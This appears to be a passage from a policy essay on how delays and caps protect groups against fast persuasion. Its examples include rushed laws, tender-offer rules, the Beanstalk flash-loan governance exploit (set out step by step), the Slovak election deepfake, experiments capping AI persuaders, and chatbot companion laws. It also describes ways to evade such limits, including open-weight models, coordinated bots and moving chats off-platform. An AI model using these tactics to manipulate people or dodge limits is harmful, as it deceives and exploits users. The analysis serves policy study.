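Legislatures can pass ordinary laws within days. In October 2001, six weeks after the attacks of 11 September, the US House of Representatives passed the Patriot Act one day after members introduced it, and the Senate passed it the next day. On a Thursday in July 2014, British ministers announced a bill that made phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications, and it was law by the following Thursday. They justified the rush by citing a European court ruling that had removed the legal basis for keeping such records, but the court had ruled three months earlier, in April. A year later, the High Court in London found part of the law unlawful.

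Procedures meant for urgent cases can also become routine. French governments can declare an "accelerated procedure", which removes the minimum gap between submitting a bill and debating it and lets them cut the readings in each chamber from two to one. Governments now use it for most of their bills.

An expiry date makes haste less dangerous, because a law that parliament passed in a week ends unless members vote for it again after the panic. The proposal to let doorstep sales lapse unless the buyer confirmed them would have reversed the default in the same way. Both the British law and several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act had expiry dates. Congress made most of those powers permanent in 2006, so an expiry date doesn't guarantee careful review, but by then members had more than four years of experience with the powers.

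### Time to answer a takeover offer

A public offer to buy a company's shares above the market price puts its shareholders under pressure to sell. Before 1968, American bidders could give shareholders only a few days to respond and buy from whoever answered first. Shareholders who waited to find out whether the price was fair risked missing the offer, so even those who suspected a bad deal had a reason to sell at once.

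Congress regulated takeover bids with the Williams Act. Under current rules, a bidder normally has to keep its offer open for at least 20 business days, and the target company's board has to give shareholders its opinion of the offer within the first ten. Shareholders who have accepted can take their shares back until the offer closes. If a bidder wants only half the company and everyone accepts, it has to buy half of each shareholder's shares. European Union law requires offers to stay open for two to ten weeks.

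The combination works better than a delay alone because it removes the reward for acting first. If a chatbot phones shareholders and tells them to sell today or lose their chance, anyone can check that claim and find it false, which isn't possible with most urgent sales pitches.

Gregg Jarrell and Michael Bradley (1980), in *The Economic Effects of Federal and State Regulations of Cash Tender Offers*, found that the average premium, the amount by which an offer exceeds the earlier market price, rose from about 32% before the Act to about 53% after it. Shareholders seem to have gained a lot from having time to compare offers, partly because rival bidders could use that time to prepare better ones. But the economy also changed in those years. Higher prices probably deterred some bidders too, and the average excludes shareholders whose companies never received an offer.

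### Beanstalk's day in the wrong place

In some online organisations, software carries out the members' decisions without anyone signing a document or releasing the money. One of them, Beanstalk, issued a cryptocurrency called Bean that was supposed to stay worth one dollar. People who deposited money with it received voting power, known as Stalk. Each proposal included code, which ran if enough members voted yes and could move the organisation's funds.

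Beanstalk had a standard procedure for proposals and an emergency one. Halborn's *Explained* describes the emergency route as needing a two-thirds majority and at least 24 hours from the proposal. On 17 April 2022 an attacker used it as follows:

1. The attacker deposited some Beans, which gave him or her the right to make proposals, and submitted code that would send Beanstalk's funds to the attacker's own account.
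2. The attacker waited a day.
3. The attacker then took out a flash loan, a loan that the borrower takes and repays within a single transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the software cancels everything in that transaction, so lenders need no security.
4. The attacker deposited the borrowed money, including about $350 million in one cryptocurrency according to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*, and received more than two-thirds of all the votes.
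5. The emergency function ran the proposal immediately. The attacker took the funds, repaid the loan and kept about $76 million.

To hold two-thirds of the votes, the attacker needed twice as many as everyone else combined. Nobody would normally buy that much of an organisation to rob it, because the theft would destroy the value of what they had bought. The flash loan changed this because the attacker needed to hold the votes for only seconds.

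*Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the developers, Beanstalk Farms, puts the theft from users at about $77 million. The total loss, including Beanstalk's own tokens, was around $182 million. Omniscia, which had audited the code, said the attacker exploited a different version from the one it had examined. The developers disputed Omniscia's account, according to Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack*.

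Beanstalk had a one-day waiting period between the proposal and the vote. Members could have read the malicious code during that day, but nobody stopped it. The proposal took effect as soon as the vote passed. A delay after the vote would have let users withdraw their money or organise a counter-vote. A simpler repair is to count only the votes that people held before voting began, which makes a loan useless to an attacker. The Paypers' *Beanstalk reports USD 182 mln attack* quotes the project's leaders blaming the theft on the lack of this protection.

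Other organisations put the delay between approval and execution, which works better. Compound, a lending service that also runs on software, holds every approved proposal for at least two days before the code can run, and it bases votes on members' holdings before voting opened. In July 2024 a group of large holders narrowly won a vote to move about $24 million into an investment product of their own. Nobody could send the money during the two days. Other members protested and negotiated, and the group withdrew its proposal. Because the delay applies to every approved proposal, the software didn't need to detect whether this one was an attack.

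A time lock fails if someone can change the proposal during the wait. In May 2023, members of Tornado Cash, a service that makes cryptocurrency payments harder to trace, approved a proposal whose author claimed it worked like an earlier one. After the vote, the author replaced the approved code with code that gave him control of the organisation. The Swedish requirement of identical wording is meant to prevent this kind of change.

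The attacker outvoted Beanstalk's members without having to persuade them. But a persuader who can talk to thousands of people at once could also build a majority that lasts only a day, and the same remedy would apply.

### Silence before an election

A required pause in campaigning helped a forger before Slovakia's election of 30 September 2023. Slovak law banned campaigning in the last 48 hours before the election. Such silence periods are common and are meant to give voters quiet time to make up their minds. Two days before the vote, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, appeared to be talking with the journalist Monika Tódová about buying votes. The recording was fake, and fact-checkers found signs that it was made with AI.

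Šimečka denied it at once, as did Tódová's newspaper. But the ban limited how far his party could campaign against it and how far broadcasters could discuss it, while anonymous accounts went on sharing it. The law could restrain politicians and broadcasters because they were identifiable and had offices or licences to lose, but it had little effect on a forger whom nobody could identify.

Progressive Slovakia won 18.0% of the vote and lost to Robert Fico's party, Smer, which won 22.9%. Some earlier polls had put Progressive Slovakia ahead, and parts of the international press called this the first election decided by a deepfake. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik (2024) reject that claim in *Beyond the Deepfake Hype*. They argue that nobody has shown that the recording changed the result, and that other causes deserve more attention, including years of disinformation from Slovak politicians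 and widespread sympathy for Russia.

The polls support those who doubt that the recording swung the election more than they support the press. Two exit polls, which asked people how they had just voted, also put Progressive Slovakia first, even though those voters had been able to hear the recording for two days. If the exit polls were still wrong by several points, the earlier polls were probably wrong too, and there may have been no sudden swing for the recording to have caused. The recording may still have changed some votes, but nobody can now say how many.

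The election silence was poorly designed even if the forgery achieved nothing. Delays in parliament give opponents time to reply before a decision, but an election silence takes that time away. Its start is also public months ahead, so anyone planning a forgery knows the best moment to release it. French law partly addresses this by forbidding candidates to raise a new controversy too late for their opponents to answer, but the rule doesn't bind anonymous accounts. Allowing replies to new accusations during the silence would help more, because it doesn't depend on finding the forger.

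In Sweden, people who have voted early can vote again at their polling station on election day, and officials then count only the later vote. Someone who voted on Thursday in anger at a recording can change her vote on Sunday if she has learned by then that the recording was fake.

### Persuaders who come back

A long delay is probably the most reliable procedure a group has against a burst of persuasion. The effect of a single conversation with an AI mostly fades within a year, as does much of the fear after an attack or a scandal. When a constitutional amendment needs two votes with an election between them, most of that influence and fear will fade before the second vote. Waits in ordinary lawmaking are shorter, often a few weeks, and help mainly by giving opponents time to answer.

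A waiting period gives less protection if the persuasion is repeated. Suppose a persuader talks to the same person every month, each conversation adds the same amount, and about 40% of its effect is left a month later, as in the experiments with GPT-4o. Just before each new conversation, the remaining effect of all the earlier ones would approach 0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + …, or two-thirds of one conversation's effect. With the 12.9 points that the newer AI models achieved, the shift would settle at about 8.6 points at its lowest each month, more than the professional canvassers achieved immediately after talking to someone. The effect on the day of a parliamentary vote would then be about the same whether the required delay was one year or five.

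Nobody has tested whether the effects add up in this way, and the total is probably smaller, since people who already agree have less room to move. Getting a stranger to talk every month is also difficult, but a chatbot that someone uses daily for work or advice already has regular contact with them. If its operator wanted to shift opinion on a law, it could do so gradually, and no date in the parliamentary calendar would interrupt the effort.

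Fake comments can also fill a consultation period. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal rules that stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others. It received about 22 million, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, many of them copies of the same few texts sent under other people's names. AI can now write a million comments that all read differently, and officials who count them will get a false idea of what the public wants. Comments still help if officials look for arguments and facts they had missed, because repeating an argument then adds nothing.

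A second chamber is a less independent check than it seems when the same persuader reaches both chambers, because members of both can then make the same mistake. An election between the votes helps because it changes some of the members and puts the question to voters. The persuader then has to convince a large share of the public as well as a few hundred politicians.

### What waiting costs

Parliaments need a fast route for emergencies such as floods and epidemics, which can do more damage in three weeks than a bad law would in a year. Delay also favours people who want to keep the law as it is. Suppose a bill has to pass five independent stages. A persuader with a 10% chance of stopping it at each stage has a 41% chance of stopping it overall, while a persuader with a 50% chance of getting a bad bill through each stage has only a 3% chance of getting it through all five. Adding stages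 therefore protects people better against persuaders who want a new law, but makes it easier for persuaders to block one. A company that profits from weak rules benefits from a long procedure, and can hire an AI to find the committee where the bill is most likely to fail.

From April 2027, 117 members of the Riksdag will be able to block any constitutional amendment at the second vote. If a persuader did get an amendment through two parliaments, 117 members could also block its repeal, which would require another election even if every other member supported it.

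It makes sense for powers that might be abused to be slow to grant and quick to revoke. Sweden's new crisis rules partly do this. The Riksdag's *KU säger ja till grundlagsändring om stärkt konstitutionell beredskap* (2026) explains that parliament needs a qualified majority to give the government special powers but can take them back at any time.

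## Slowing the AI down

A chatbot can talk to members of parliament every day during a year-long waiting period between two votes. Neither the waiting period nor a second-signature requirement limits those conversations. Other rules limit contact directly, by capping how much an AI writes, how quickly it replies, how many people it can reach or how long a conversation can last.

### Coached debaters against a capped AI

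The best test of such a limit is the second experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which 43 of the elite debaters who had lost to the AI came back to face it again. The researchers tried to close the gap between them and the AI by training the debaters and slowing down the AI.

The researchers trained the debaters with a coaching tool built around the AI that had won. Debaters could chat with the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person. They could also pick any moment in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written in their place. After two four-hour sessions with the tool, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage point (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be chance. The AI still beat them by 4.1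 points.

The researchers slowed the AI down by giving it the debaters' pace from the first experiment, with targets of 92 seconds and 51 words per reply. Software could impose the delay, but the length was harder to control because some models kept writing more than instructed and others wrote less. The researchers therefore set a new length target each day. If E is the average length they wanted, M the average so far and p the share of conversations already collected, the next day's target was (E − pM)/(1 − p). For example, with 40% of the conversations done and an average of 60 words, they would tell the AI to write (51 − 0.4 × 60)/0.6 = 45 words. The replies ended up averaging 55 words.

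| | Words per reply | Seconds before reply | Turns | Checkable claims per conversation | Effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | about 4.6 | 9.7 |
| Capped AI | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | about 12 | about 9.7 |
| Uncapped AI | 294 | under 1 | 6.5 | about 37 | about 13.8 |

With the cap, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The debaters' claims and the two AI effects are calculated from the differences reported in the paper.

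### Most of the effect survives

The cap only removed the AI's advantage over some of the best-trained human persuaders in the world, who by then had done about 16 hours of paid preparation, including the coaching. The capped AI still moved people by nearly ten points. The cap cut the AI's text by about 82%, from roughly 1,900 words per conversation to 350, but its effect by only about 30%. This is partly because the capped AI made more checkable claims per 100 words, about 3.4 compared with 1.9 without the cap.

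A cap on an AI's replies reduces the risk of persuasion but doesn't guarantee that any given attempt will fail. A bounds check in Rust gives stronger protection because it makes every out-of-range memory access fail, which removes that class of attack.

A tighter cap would probably weaken the AI further, but only an extremely tight one would make it harmless. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling added about the same amount. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 per doubling. If that trend continued downwards, the effect would reach zero at about one claim per conversation, and a chatbot that can state only one fact would be useless for other purposes too. This is a rough guess from two data points, and the coached debaters don't fit the trend well,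 since they matched the capped AI with fewer than half as many claims.

The experiment limited the length and speed of the AI's replies together, so it can't show which mattered. Participants' ratings suggest it was mostly length. Under these limits, ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by about 11.8 points out of 100, while ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only six or seven. If the loss of information explains most of the limits' effect, a rule that delays the AI's replies without shortening them would achieve much less than the experiment suggests.

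The cap also made the AI seem 7.5 points more human on the same scale. Long, instant replies are one of the clearest signs that a machine is writing, so a rule that forces an AI to write like a person also makes it easier to mistake for a person.

### More turns, more days, more accounts

A capped AI could make as many claims as an uncapped one by talking for longer. It made 12 claims in 6.4 turns, or about 1.9 per turn, so it would need about 20 turns to reach the uncapped AI's 37. The person would spend about half an hour waiting for replies, plus the time it took to type her own. The experiment ended every conversation after ten turns at most, so it didn't test whether a longer one would restore the AI's lead. People stayed with the capped AI for almost as many turns as with the uncapped one, but the researchers were paying them. Someone who chats with an AI companion for an hour every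 evening would easily reach 20 turns.

The persuader could also come back the next day. Three capped conversations contain about as many claims as one uncapped conversation, and the decay curves that fit the earlier measurements imply that most of one evening's effect remains the next evening. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect, but a cap on each reply doesn't stop a persuader from trying. A weekly limit on the total text sent to each person would prevent this if the enforcer could tell that the same persuader was behind all of it. A fraudster could put three slow bots into one group chat, where they would look like three separate people who agreed.

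The cap also doesn't limit the number of conversations. A debater can talk to perhaps four people an hour, but running ten thousand capped chatbots at once would be like employing ten thousand coached world-class debaters, which is more than exist.

### Who could enforce a cap

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can cut off every reply at a set length and hold it back for a set time. It would have to do this with ordinary software, because the models in the experiment followed instructions about length only loosely. But people also use these chatbots to explain contracts and write computer programs, which take far more than 51 words. The company would therefore have to recognise persuasive conversations and cap only those. Like a bank's fraud software, it would miss some cases and wrongly flag others. Its customers could also move to a competitor with no cap.

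A cap on how much an AI can say would also remove accurate information. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an AI that persuades with large amounts of information could leave people better informed, if the information is true. How accurate it is depends on the model. Some of the models they tested were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate.

A provider's cap does not affect people who run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. People who run such a model on their own computers decide how long and how fast it writes, and they can remove any delay the developer built in. Fraud gangs and covert political campaigns have the most reason to do this, so the cap would mainly restrict persuaders who were already willing to follow rules.

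A messaging platform is better placed to slow the AI down, because the persuader's messages pass through it whichever model wrote them. It could limit how much an unknown account may send to someone who has never replied, or how many new conversations an account may start in a day, without working out whether a human or an AI is typing. American mobile carriers already make businesses register their bulk texting and limit how much each one can send. Such limits would also inconvenience honest users less, since few people need to write to hundreds of strangers.

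A platform's limit on the pace of messages is weak because a persuader can move the conversation elsewhere. Fraudsters often ask a new contact to continue on another app, and a persuader could invite a user to a chat window on his own website, where only he controls the pace. If the platform exempts her saved contacts, he will ask her to save him. The limit therefore works best at the very beginning of contact, when few people reply to strangers anyway.

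### What forwarding limits did on WhatsApp

WhatsApp has tried slowing messages down on a very large scale. In 2018, after false rumours about child kidnappers led to lynchings in India, it limited users there to forwarding a message to five chats at a time, and users elsewhere to 20. In January 2019 it extended the limit of five to everyone. In April 2020 it lowered the limit to one chat at a time for messages that had already passed through a chain of five or more forwards.

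WhatsApp said that the limit of five cut forwarding by about 25% worldwide, and that the number of highly forwarded messages fell by 70% within weeks of the stricter rule. Outsiders can't easily check these figures because WhatsApp encrypts the messages. The 70% drop also came in the early weeks of the pandemic, when people's messaging habits were changing for other reasons.

Outside researchers studied WhatsApp's forwarding limits using data from public groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia and a model of how epidemics spread. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), de Freitas Melo, Vieira and colleagues concluded that the limits can delay a message considerably but don't stop one that people are very keen to share.

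If everyone who gets a message forwards it to as many new chats as the limit allows, a message with a limit of 20 reaches 3.2 million chats in the fifth round of forwarding. With a limit of five, it reaches only 3,125 chats in the fifth round and passes 3.2 million in the tenth. Cutting the limit to a quarter therefore only doubles the number of rounds. Real messages spread far less efficiently, but the delay can still be enough for a newspaper or the police to deny a rumour before most people have seen it.

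WhatsApp's forwarding limits apply to true and false messages alike, so nobody at the company has to read or judge the messages. This makes the limits hard to argue with, but they protect people poorly against an AI persuader, which can write a new message for each person instead of forwarding one. The equivalent for an AI would be a limit on how many conversations one account can start.

### Notices every three hours

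Lawmakers have mostly regulated how long people spend with AI companions, chatbots that simulate a continuing relationship, rather than the speed or length of the AI's replies. Nearly all of these laws require a notice, after which the conversation can continue immediately.

New York's AI companion law has been in force since 5 November 2025. Companies must show every user a notice at the start of a session, and at least every three hours after that, stating that the companion is a computer program that can't feel human emotions (Morrison Foerster, *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, 2025). The state can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that breaks the rule. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires repeated notices only for users the company knows are minors. At least every three hours, the company must remind them that the chatbot isn't human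 and suggest a break.

MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) compares the rules in eleven states as of the middle of the year.

| Where | Who gets the repeated notice | How often | Must the conversation stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, Rhode Island | All users | Every 3 hours | No |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | Minors | Every 3 hours | No |
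| Connecticut, Washington | All users | Every 3 hours for adults, every hour for minors | No |
| China | All users | Every 2 hours of continuous use | No |
| China's mode for minors | Minors | Depends on the settings | Only if someone sets a time limit |

Other places don't set an interval. Maine requires a clear notice without saying how often, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), and Utah requires one before the chatbot starts or when the user asks whether it is an AI.

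China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. The December 2025 draft would have required companies to ask users to take a break after two hours (SiliconANGLE, 2025), but the final text only requires them to remind users to watch the time. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists this reminder among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence. But in the full text, which the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa has translated, the reminder is in a separate sentence that covers any continuous use.

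These notices come too late to interrupt the persuasion that researchers have measured. The attitude conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, while the notices appear after two hours in China and after one or three hours under other rules. The American laws mostly exempt customer service and shopping tools, and China's rules exempt customer service and work assistants, so a chatbot selling investments could fall outside them. Lawmakers wrote these rules with lonely people, children and self-harm in mind, which probably explains the timing and the exemptions.

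Some lesser-known parts of the Chinese rules are more useful against a persuader. When a user asks to leave, the company running the chatbot must end the session promptly and can't keep her talking. If it finds that she is clearly losing a large amount of property, or is about to, it must step in and contact her guardian or emergency contact. This brings in someone outside the conversation, as the copied notifications from Singapore's retirement savings scheme do. But the company has to notice the loss first, and the rule won't help her if the company is the one taking the money.

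### Newer laws for children

American states have since moved from requiring notices to regulating how chatbots are designed, though so far mainly for children. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the California bills signed on 10 September include limits on chatbot sessions. If those limits end the conversation, they go further than any of the state notices. Parents will also be able to switch off "persistent memory", which lets a chatbot recall earlier conversations, according to CBN's *After Teen's Death, California Passes 'Adam's Law' to Regulate AI Chatbots*.

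New York's new law, which takes effect in January 2027, bans companion chatbots from using twelve features with anyone under 18. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026) lists them, including flattery, emotional appeals, encouraging the child to keep the conversations secret and using personal matters they mentioned in an earlier session.

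The limits on memory matter most for repeated persuasion. A chatbot that can't use what a child told it last week loses much of what makes a long relationship persuasive. An auditor can test such a rule by telling the chatbot something personal, opening a new session and checking whether it comes up. The ban on flattery is much harder to check because the law doesn't define flattery. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that the broad wording raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

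### What people do while they wait

A compulsory delay helps only if people use it to think, and the evidence that they do is weak. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 Americans worked on writing or advice tasks with GPT-4o. The software made them wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each reply began. The delay made no measurable difference to how many questions they asked or how often they copied the AI's text.

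The delay did change what people thought of the replies. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the replies 5.76 for thoughtfulness after two seconds, 6.09 after nine and 6.11 after 20, although the same model wrote them all. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% said it suggested the AI was thinking. Only five described using the time themselves, for example to plan their next question. A persuader might therefore add a short delay to make its answers look more considered. These participants wanted help, and nobody was trying to change their minds, so people under pressure may behave differently. The waits were also much shorter than 92 seconds.

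Making people do something during the wait seems to work better. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose ingredients to swap in meals, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the advice, others had to wait half a minute for it, and others saw it only if they asked. These groups followed wrong advice less often than people who were simply given the advice with an explanation, but still too often. People tended to dislike the designs that helped most, which gives companies a reason not to use them. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy thinking hard, so the designs may not help some of the people who need them most.

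Deciding first probably protects people better from a bad recommendation than from an AI that argues back, which may undo much of the benefit by answering their reasons one by one. Everyone in Hackenburg and colleagues' attitude experiments had rated the position before the conversation began, and the uncapped AI still moved their ratings by about 13 points, though a rating is a weaker commitment than a decision.

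Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, distinguish mere waiting, which they expect to annoy people, from obstacles that give people something to think about. They propose showing users two AI systems that disagree. They haven't tested this on people, but it would at least give users a reason to doubt, which a delay alone doesn't.

### Breaks that backfire or don't hold

Gambling regulators have long used compulsory breaks, but one experiment suggests that an empty break can increase the craving to gamble. In *Breaks in Play*, Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues (2016) had university students play simulated blackjack, either without stopping or with a compulsory break of three or eight minutes. Craving was higher after a break, and highest after the eight-minute one. The students played in a laboratory and had little to lose, so the result may not carry over to addicted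 gamblers. Still, it suggests that interrupting an absorbing activity can make people keener to return to it. The same could happen if an app cuts off a conversation just as the AI has promised to tell a user how to save her money.

China has tried much stricter limits on video games. From November 2019, companies could let minors play for only 90 minutes on most days and three hours on public holidays. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) looked for an effect in records of about seven billion hours of play. Their paper, *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, counts an account as heavy if someone played on it for more than four hours a day, six days a week. The share of heavy play didn't fall after the rule began, and an individual account was slightly more likely to be heavy in any given week.

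The records didn't include players' ages, so a real drop among minors could have been hidden by the much larger number of adults. The study also covers only part of the industry and predates the stricter 2021 rule, which cut playing time to one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and holidays. Still, if companies had enforced the limit well, the data would probably have shown some effect. A child can get round the limit by using a parent's or grandparent's account, or by playing a game whose maker doesn't check. Session limits on chatbots can be avoided in a similar way, because someone who reaches the limit in one app can paste the conversation into another.
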